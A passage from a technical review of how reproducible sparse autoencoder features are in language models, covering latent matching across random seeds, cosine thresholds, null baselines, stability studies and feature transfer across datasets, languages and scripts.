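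Researchers can also drop the threshold and ask only whether matching by encoder and matching by decoder choose the same counterpart. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with two autoencoders trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, one on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. The two methods agreed on a counterpart for 66.6% of the latents, but only 2.2% also met the 0.7 threshold. The two criteria correspond roughly to the configural and metric levels, though 66.6% agreement is weak evidence even of the configural level. In a similar comparison, one pair with low cosines had a label about the word "average" in one dictionary and about mathematical formatting in the other.

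Agreement between the two runs also needs its own null baseline. Autoencoders commonly start training with each latent's decoder direction equal to its encoder vector. Two such dictionaries would agree on every counterpart before training, even though both were random.

The fourth method compares the latents' values on the same texts. The researcher runs both autoencoders, records each latent's value on every token, and looks for pairs whose values rise and fall together. This also works across models with different internal axes, where a cosine between directions would be meaningless. But correlation ignores scale, so a latent with values of 2, 4 and 6 on three tokens would correlate perfectly with one whose values are 1, 2 and 3.

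*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared matching by direction with matching by activity on an image model, recording each latent's average value on 50,000 images. Both procedures ranked the competing training methods in the same order, which is reassuring for anyone choosing a training method but doesn't show that the two procedures pair up the same latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training brought decoder directions into closer agreement while agreement in activations and function lagged behind, which is a reason to check both direction and activity.

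### Is 0.7 high enough?

Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If both have length one, the second has a component of length 0.7 along the first and a slightly larger component, of length √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71, at right angles to it.

A cosine threshold meant to identify matching latents can link unrelated features, as Leask and colleagues' blue-square latent shows. If the blue and square features have equal strength and are at right angles, the combined latent points halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.707, so it counts as a match for both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

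The psychologists' benchmarks of 0.85 and 0.95 are much stricter than 0.7, but they come from short lists of loadings, where chance similarity is higher. In 768 dimensions, the similarity between unrelated directions is far below 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore good for ruling out coincidence, but passing it is weak evidence that two features are the same.

Researchers chose the threshold mostly because of how the data look. The cosines in Paulo and Belrose's main comparison fell into a high group and a low group. In their preprint, the average was 0.72 for latents on which the encoder and decoder runs agreed and 0.33 for the others. A threshold at the first group's average leaves out many of that group's latents.

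Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowered the share of stable latents for every type of autoencoder but didn't change how the types ranked. The choice of threshold therefore probably doesn't much affect whether one training method appears more stable than another. It does affect the match rate itself, so instead of stating only that 60% of latents match, it would be better to report the rate at thresholds of 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95.

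### What chance would produce

To find the cosine that two random directions would have in d dimensions, turn the axes so that the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/d. Since the cosine is zero on average, its standard deviation is

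1/√d = 1/√768 = 0.036

But matching picks the best of many candidates. The probability that one random cosine exceeds t is at most about e^(−dt²/2), so among n latents the expected number above t is at most about n times that. This number falls to 1 at

t = √(2 ln n / d)

For n = 16,384 and d = 768, ln n is 9.70 and t is 0.159. So 0.16 is a convenient upper bound on the average best cosine, which is actually closer to 0.14.

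Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives this null baseline more exactly, to within 0.03% of simulations. The baseline depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, chance was about 0.30, so the average best cosine of 0.73 between Liu's dictionaries was only 2.44 times chance.

In 768 dimensions, the same formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁸¹ that a random pair reaches 0.7. We therefore learn very little from beating this null, because almost any shared influence on the dictionaries would be enough to beat it. One such influence is the shape of the activations. If most of their variation lay in 100 of the 768 dimensions, and random latents pointed only within those 100, the ceiling would rise from 0.16 to 0.44 without either dictionary having found a feature.

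Other scores need their own null baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders with some weights frozen at random values. On a test of predicting a concept from five latents, these autoencoders scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones.

A stricter null for match rates is an untrained language model, which has the same architecture and reads the same text but has random weights. Researchers train autoencoders on its activations and compare their features. Any matches come from the text, the architecture and the autoencoders' training, not from anything the language model learned. If the match rate were 60% on the trained model and 20% on the untrained one, only the 40-point difference would be evidence of learned features. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features fell sharply in the untrained copy.

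### Measure seed-to-seed agreement first

Suppose researchers train five autoencoders on web pages and five on code, all at the same layer of one model and each with a different seed. They can compare 10 pairs of web dictionaries, 10 pairs of code dictionaries and 25 mixed pairs. Suppose also that 60% of latents match within a condition and 45% across conditions.

When both dictionaries are trained on the same kind of data, 60% of the latents have a match, compared with 45% when the kind of data differs. Changing the data therefore lowers the match rate by 15 points, a quarter of the matches one would otherwise expect. A team that had trained only one dictionary on each kind of data would have seen only the 45%, and might have wrongly concluded that more than half of all features depend on the training data.

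If the gap is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, the condition affects which latents an autoencoder learns. But 15% of the model's features aren't necessarily missing from one kind of text, because many latents may have moved slightly, so that pairs at 0.72 are now at 0.68. The 45% may not all be the same features in both conditions, since blue-square latents count too. The 40% without a match may still describe something real that each dictionary divides up differently.

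Averages also don't show whether a particular feature is invariant. Researchers can test that with Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance rate, the share of other dictionaries that contain a match for a given latent. If a toxic persona latent reappeared in all four other web dictionaries and in none of the five code dictionaries, the training data would be the likely cause of the difference. If it reappeared in two of the four and two of the five, the latent would simply be unreliable.

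*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for its Gemini dictionaries. Among those with 32,768 latents, 54.5% of latents had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed, and about 48.5% had a match in every larger dictionary. The second figure looks much less alarming given the first, but the two aren't strictly comparable, because the second requires several matches at once and comes from a different matching procedure.

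For the within-condition runs to be a fair baseline, each run should train on its own sample of text. Paulo and Belrose gave their autoencoders exactly the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of the seed. In a comparison of web pages with code, that baseline would overstate the effect of the type of text, because the web and code runs also differ in which particular texts they saw. Some of the 15 points might appear between two different samples of web pages.

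Shared starting weights can cause the opposite problem by making dictionaries from different conditions agree more than they should. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. The dictionaries compared by Ghosh and colleagues may also have shared starting weights. In two of their three example pairs, the matching latents have the same number in both dictionaries (latent 2782 matches latent 2782, for example), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated.

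The comparisons also aren't independent. Five dictionaries form 10 pairs, but one unusual dictionary affects four of them, so a margin of error that treats the 10 results as independent would be too small. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats the pairs as dependent for this reason.

Studies of fine-tuning need a version of the same control. Researchers often train an autoencoder on the original model and then retrain it at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes a "null step", in which the autoencoder is retrained in the same way while the language model stays frozen, so any movement of the latents comes from the retraining. This controls only for changes in the autoencoder. The comparisons in which the language model does change all use one sequence of checkpoints,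 so they can't show whether another fine-tuning run would have moved the same latents.

### An existing criterion

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the insides of models, includes measurement invariance among its criteria. It describes the configural, metric and scalar levels, and requires at least metric invariance for comparisons between models. But two of its pages define the criterion differently from each other. *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires comparable results across model sizes, model families and prompt templates. The *Case Study* of autoencoder features, which marks the criterion as untested, instead defines it in terms of different subsets of the data and different layers, so a latent could easily pass one test and fail the other.

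The pass conditions differ too. The criterion page requires a classifier trained on one model to do better than chance on another, which is a low bar. It also requires that scores not differ significantly between prompt templates, but a study can meet that condition by using too few prompts to detect a difference.

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* page requires that scores for matching circuits (groups of model components that carry out a task together) in models of the same family differ by no more than the standard deviation across seeds. This makes the test easier to pass with an unreliable instrument, since a difference of 0.08 fails if the standard deviation is 0.02 but passes if it is 0.10.

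Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* mainly tests whether circuits keep the same ranking across conditions. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance, and one below 0.7 as a violation. Adding 0.5 to every score in one condition wouldn't change the ranking, so the correlation can't test scalar invariance. The page adds an item-by-item check for scalar invariance and treats flags on more than 20% of items as substantial non-invariance.

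The framework's advice on baselines is more useful for latents. It recommends a separate untrained baseline for each model, because two models can score differently before training. For claims that span model families, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* requires researchers to report how they matched components and what score they would expect by chance.

### A short protocol

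For a single named feature, these requirements suggest the following steps:

1. Write down the finding, the condition that will change, the matching rule and the result that would count as failure before training anything. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, did this by storing a timestamped record of its predictions and scoring code.
2. Apply the original dictionary to the new condition, and check its reconstruction error there.
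3. Train several new dictionaries in each condition, with different starting weights and different samples of data.
4. Measure the match rate within each condition, then across them, at more than one threshold. Run the same procedure on an untrained model.
5. Find the named latent's counterparts, and count how many dictionaries in each condition have one.
6. On the same new texts, compare the counterparts' values, firing thresholds and errors.
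7. Steer and ablate with each counterpart at values that it normally takes, and do the same with random latents that fire about as often.
8. Report the highest level that the feature reached and any step left out. Song and colleagues accept that a one-off study may not be able to afford a second training run, but say that it should then list the missing comparison as a limitation.

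## Do the same features return when only the random seed changes?

Researchers can test an autoencoder's reliability by training it again on the same activations with a different random seed. The agreement between the two runs sets a ceiling for every other comparison, because dictionaries from different layers or kinds of text usually also have different seeds.

### Two dictionaries, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree on a match. The cosine similarities of the paired latents had two peaks, one for close matches and one for fairly unrelated pairs.

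Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Dictionary size may partly explain the low overlap. On Pythia, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training.

Adding dictionaries trained with different seeds slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The share seemed to be leveling off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many dictionaries one trained.

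Many of these unshared latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose automatically labeled every latent in two of the dictionaries and scored the labels. Latents shared by more dictionaries had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One example the paper picked out is a latent that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

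### Ninety-six dictionaries

With two dictionaries, a latent either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, so that they could estimate how often each latent returns. They took one dictionary as the anchor and computed the reappearance rate of each of its latents,

p̂_i = X_i / N

where N is the number of other dictionaries, here 95, and X_i is how many of them contain a match for latent i, at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95, and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than four.

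About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, with 38% in between. The average p̂ was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries would typically match on about 75% of their latents. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the matching rule was looser (it ignored the encoder), the dictionaries were half the size, and the activations came from the residual stream.

These percentages vary a lot between settings. Elsewhere in the same paper, the figures for this layer and dictionary size are 45% stable and 8% unstable. The unstable share was only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, but 47% in a dictionary of 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. A researcher therefore has to measure reliability again for a new model instead of reusing another model's figure.

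As the team increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The type of autoencoder made a larger difference. In the table, explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

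| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, and the ReLU and TopK rows fit it. But JumpReLU with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. Some of the instability therefore comes from TopK itself and isn't needed for good reconstruction.

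Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues instead found TopK the most stable on Pythia 160M, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many latents that rarely fired, and these matched poorly. The studies used different measures, and Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type by how consistent the resulting dictionaries were. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement, so we can safely say that ReLU is more stable only for particular training runs.

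### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones. In the main GPT-2 setting, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average stable latent fired on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group gives about 38 stable latents and about three unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token.

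To find out how much each group contributes, the team set N randomly chosen stable latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, then did the same with 4N unstable latents. The larger number more than makes up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate, since 400 of them fire about 0.72 times per token in total, compared with about 0.44 times for 100 stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

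This is good evidence that the average unstable latent contributes little on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about any particular latent. A latent that fires only on rare but important text, such as instructions for a crime, would hardly affect an average over web pages even if the model relied on it heavily.

Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, 39% of the unstable ones had a label containing the word "substring", compared with 11% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in the labels of 4% of the unstable ones and 32% of the stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on "no longer" and similar expressions. When the team gave GPT-5 only the labels of 100 latents, it sorted them into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

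In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, too, latents that fired more often matched better. The average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with similar directions also tended to have similar labels. A language model rated the labels' similarity at 8.3 out of 10 on average for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines.

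### The same test on an untrained model

A good label doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 latents from each dictionary. To score a label, they marked tokens in a text and asked a language model whether the latent fires on those tokens.

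In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained models, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

Labels for latents from random models may score well because a random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for the word "tank", and the label "the word tank" will score well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models did mostly fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while in trained models, latents fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. The team claims that average label scores can't show whether autoencoders learn more from trained models, but explicitly doesn't claim that they learn nothing more.

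Stability does distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in an untrained GPT-2 than in a trained one, and this held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though the labels could still score highly. Training a second dictionary would therefore have revealed a difference that a researcher looking only at labels could have missed.

It's less obvious why the latents of a random network should be unstable if many of them just detect words. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, so each seed may have produced latents for a different subset of words. If so, part of the collapse is due to the size of the dictionary, and a latent could be unstable even though it detects something that is really in the activations.

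### Different axes for the same space?

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing. Two dictionaries might cover the same subspace (a flat region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole) with different latents, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

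The team showed that this can happen in a synthetic model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 features in the plane returned only about 25% of the time. The subspaces spanned by those latents were still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

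Rotating the axes within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though. A cosine of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees on either side, so a random direction in the plane has a 25% chance of matching any given latent there. If another dictionary had even five latents pointing in random directions in the plane, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A return rate of 25% suggests that the autoencoders either placed very few latents in the plane or mixed these features with others outside it.

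In the real GPT-2 dictionaries, the main directions among one seed's unstable latents also described another seed's unstable latents well. But the unstable latents filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. An equally large set of stable latents filled about 620. The unstable latents' share of the space was much larger than the 2 of 32 dimensions in the synthetic model, and the team acknowledges that the synthetic model doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

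So the unstable latents aren't pure noise, because noise would not concentrate in any particular region. Each dictionary divides up that region differently, and it is still unknown whether GPT-2 has definite features there.

### Which latents will return?

Training dozens of dictionaries is expensive, and most published findings rely on only one. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can predict a latent's stability from a single training run. They trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded latents with a match in only one.

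They then trained a simple classifier on six statistics for each latent: how often it fires, its average value when it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and its crowding. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.869, which means it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Crowding alone reached 0.816 and firing frequency alone only 0.610. Adding frequency to crowding hardly helped.

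Crowded latents were the stable ones. The team had expected the opposite, because different seeds could learn different directions in a crowded region, as in the synthetic plane. The 20 features that failed to return in the synthetic model were by far the most crowded, so the team's result counts against that model as a general account of instability.

A crowded latent might have more chances to match something nearby, so the team ran two checks. First, they rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its shape but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance. Second, they compared when the latents fired. The activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Most stable latents therefore have a specific counterpart that responds to the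 same tokens. The second check covered only stable latents, so we can't use it to determine whether unstable latents divide up a shared subspace.

A classifier trained on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, close to the 0.852 scored by a classifier trained on Pythia 160M itself. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled to GPT-2's range, but 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Researchers could use such a classifier to choose which latents in a published dictionary to re-examine, as long as they first test it on a similar model.

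Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every run within each study, so a replication with a new sample of text would probably find less agreement.

### Repeatable and correct

A latent that returns with every seed could still fail to match a true feature every time, just as a questionnaire can produce the same error with every patient. Checking this requires data whose true features are known, which so far means synthetic data.

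Song and colleagues found that autoencoders trained with different seeds can each recover nearly all the true features and still learn different dictionaries. They generated data from 80 features and trained TopK autoencoders with 160 latents. When they paired each true feature with a latent, the average cosine similarity was 0.95. When they paired all 160 latents with those from another seed, the average was only 0.77, because each dictionary had 80 more latents than there were features, and these extra latents differed between seeds. A low match rate between seeds therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has missed the true features.

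*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of the opposite error. On data with 100 known features, ordinary TopK dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other but 0.48 with the true features. If two latents each have a cosine of c with a true feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about c², which is never larger than c. These dictionaries agreed with each other more than with the true features, so they must have shared some of their errors.

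Wang, Quach and colleagues proposed the ordered autoencoder to reduce differences between seeds. Its loss averages the reconstruction error from using only the first ℓ latents, over many values of ℓ. The first latent therefore has to be useful on its own, the second has to add as much as possible to the first, and so on. Training should then produce the same latents in the same order for every seed.

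The team proved that this recovers the true features exactly under ideal conditions. Every activation must be a sum of at most m features, any 2m features must be linearly independent, and the features must have a definite order by how often they occur. In the synthetic test, the dictionaries' cosine with the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81, and the cosine between seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. If the seeds' errors were unrelated, the cosine between seeds would be 0.81² = 0.66, so the seeds no longer seem to share errors. The test favored the method, however, because the team had built the right kind of order into the data.

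The results are less favorable on language models. On Gemma 2 2B, the first thousand or so of 4,096 latents were more stable than in a comparable method that orders latents only in groups, but the full dictionary was less stable. The team warns that imposing the wrong order could suppress other equally valid descriptions.

In a further experiment, two ordered autoencoders started from the same random weights but trained on Pythia 70M activations from different texts. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8. The team suspects that the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights, in which case their agreement is not evidence about Pythia.

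Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, penalizing the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left about 90% of the latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to about 600.

Jedryszek and Crook's baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with about half when the penalty was added. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at the same layer of the same model without a penalty, using a dictionary half the size. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by shrinking the dictionary, but they didn't test this against an ordinary dictionary of about 1,700 latents.

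They offer some evidence that the surviving latents are more useful. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without. But they steered only with latents that had a valid label, and with the penalty, 115 of the 300 sampled latents had none. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%, only slightly above the 6.3% without the penalty.

Another approach, the archetypal autoencoder, restricts where latents can point by tying each decoder direction to examples from the training data. Runs with different seeds therefore build their directions from similar examples. Researchers developed these autoencoders for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get them to reconstruct text activations competitively. Even if they did reconstruct text competitively, any added agreement between seeds might come from the examples rather than from the model's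 own features.

Pooling keeps the latents from several seeds without requiring them to match across seeds. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight dictionaries into one and compared it with a single dictionary of the same total size. On three language models, the pooled dictionaries had stability scores between 0.63 and 0.75, and the single ones between 0.20 and 0.37.

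Much of this gain could come from the definition of the score, which is the average, over all latents, of the highest cosine with any latent in the four other runs. Each latent in a single large dictionary is compared with four other dictionaries, while each latent in a pool of eight smaller dictionaries is compared with 32. A latent with an independent 25% chance of returning in each dictionary has a 68% chance of at least one match among four and is almost certain to have one among 32. Its score would therefore rise even if it were no more likely to return in any given dictionary.

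Pooling also leaves many near-copies of the same latent. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by ablating 20 latents, the pooled dictionary did worse than the single large one for all four pairs of professions they tested. They suggest that other copies of the gender latents remained active.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the copies by merging latents with a cosine of 0.7 or more. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that returned most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

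Selecting latents that return across seeds is a sensible way to build a dictionary whose latents other researchers can find again. But because the latents were chosen for returning, their high return rate is no evidence that they are the model's features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic model, the same selection would tend to discard the latents for the 20 features in the plane, a fifth of the features the autoencoder was supposed to find.

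## Does a trained autoencoder measure the same thing on different kinds of text?

To compare random seeds, researchers retrain the dictionary and keep the text the same. They can also keep the dictionary and change the text, for example from English to Serbian or from encyclopedia passages to equations. They then don't need to match features before comparing activations, just as they wouldn't need to match questions if they used one questionnaire in two countries.

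### Why a latent might stay silent

Suppose a latent for sarcasm fires when its score is above 1.0. The encoder computes that score from the whole activation, so everything the model represents at a token contributes to it, including the language of the text. Sarcasm adds 1.5. In English, everything else adds up to a baseline of 0.2, so a sarcastic sentence scores 1.7 and the latent fires. In another language the baseline is −0.8, so a sarcastic sentence scores 0.7 and the latent does not fire, although the model represents the sarcasm just as strongly.

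Two other problems would look the same from outside:

| Case | Score without sarcasm | Score with sarcasm | Latent's value with sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Lower baseline | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Weaker response | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No representation of sarcasm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The latent's value is zero in the last three rows, but the scores before the threshold distinguish them. With a lower baseline, sarcasm still adds 1.5, so only the intercept has changed and scalar invariance fails. With a weaker response, sarcasm adds 0.6, so metric invariance fails. If sarcasm adds nothing, the model may lack the concept in that language, or may represent it along a direction this latent doesn't detect. A classifier trained on activations from that language could help distinguish these two cases.

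In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also become inactive on new text even if its own score is unchanged, because enough other latents now score higher.

Real latents often exceed their thresholds by a margin similar to the one in the example. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that the median active latent at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B had a value 1.67 times its threshold, and that 12% of active latents were within 10% of theirs. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) used translations of phrases that strongly activated latents in Gemma 2 2B. Latent values were 26% lower at layer 6, and 20% lower at layer 25, for languages such as Hindi and Catalan than for languages with more training text. A 20% drop would leave the median latent above its threshold but deactivate any latent whose value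 had been less than 1.25 times its threshold. Combining the two results gives only a rough estimate, because they come from different models and machine translation may have lost some of the phrases' meaning.

Firing rates can hint at whether a latent's baseline or its response differs between kinds of text. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports a slang latent that fired on 59.9% of English slang texts and 7.8% of literal ones, but on only 24.0% and 2.8% in Hebrew. Suppose the latent's scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The average score is then 1.42 standard deviations below the firing threshold for literal English texts and 0.25 above it for English slang, so slang raises the score by 1.67 standard deviations. In Hebrew, slang raises it by 1.20, and the average for literal texts is 0.49 lower than in English. On these assumptions, the latent has both a lower baseline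 and a weaker response in Hebrew, although the smaller rise could also mean that the Hebrew slang was milder.

### Can the model answer the question?

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents for an abstract concept, answerability, transfer between kinds of English text. A question is answerable if the model has the information it needs to answer it. They searched the roughly 131,000 latents of an autoencoder trained on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. For each of the best latents, they fitted a scale and a cut-off on 2,000 SQuAD questions, then applied both unchanged to four other datasets. They did the same with a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the residual stream.

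| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Test questions | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer | 1,800 | Best latents about 80% correct, probe about 90% |
| IDK | A short text leaves out, say, where an arrest took place | 484 | A few latents matched the probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage | 2,000 | Latents did badly |
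| Equations | One variable has no given value | 2,000 | Several latents and the probe did well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a person with a made-up name | 600 | A few latents did well, the probe badly |

The probe beat the latents by about ten points on SQuAD but, like them, transferred unevenly to the other datasets. Its accuracy on those datasets also varied widely when the team retrained it on different SQuAD questions. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method, so the uneven transfer came from the kind of question and not from small changes in phrasing.

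The dictionary did contain good latents for the other datasets. The team searched each dataset separately and always found a latent with over 80% accuracy. At layer 20, however, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search had picked. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

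So the dictionary may have separate latents for separate kinds of unanswerable question, and none for answerability in general. But a shifted baseline could also explain some of the failures. Suppose a latent scores 0.2 on unanswerable SQuAD questions and 1.7 on answerable ones, with the fitted cut-off halfway, at 0.95. If equations raise the baseline by 1.0, the scores become 1.2 and 2.7. Every equation is then above the cut-off, so accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, although the latent still separates the two groups perfectly. Refitting only the cut-off would show how much of the loss came from the baseline. The latents' own firing thresholds can't be the main cause, because Heindrich and colleagues used pre-threshold scores for their main results and found the same overall pattern with post-threshold ones.

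A latent selected by comparing two datasets may respond to words that happen to be more common in one of them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seemed to detect reasoning, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few tokens associated with these latents into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of them. Using a language model, the researchers found texts without reasoning that activated the remaining latents, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Such latents would appear to transfer to any dataset with the right vocabulary and fail on the others.

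### One language in two scripts

The answerability datasets differ in subject, length and style at once. Serbian allows a much cleaner comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts a sentence from one script to the other without changing its words or meaning.

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) first ran five Gemma 3 models on 30 sentences in two scripts and recorded which latents were active at each sentence's last token. Karne measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for paraphrases within one script and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while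 the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

The second study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and had native speakers check the paraphrases. These are its averages over all layers of Gemma 3 27B:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
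| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

If two texts activate the same number of latents, an overlap of J means they share 2J/(1 + J) of them. That is 84% for the two scripts, 56% for the Russian paraphrase and 23% for the unrelated sentence. So these latents respond in good part to meaning, or at least to something that translation preserves. But about one in six active latents changes when only the script changes. Measurement noise can't explain this, because running the same text through the same model and dictionary twice gives an overlap of 1. Cyrillic text also breaks into more tokens, but the difference in token counts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

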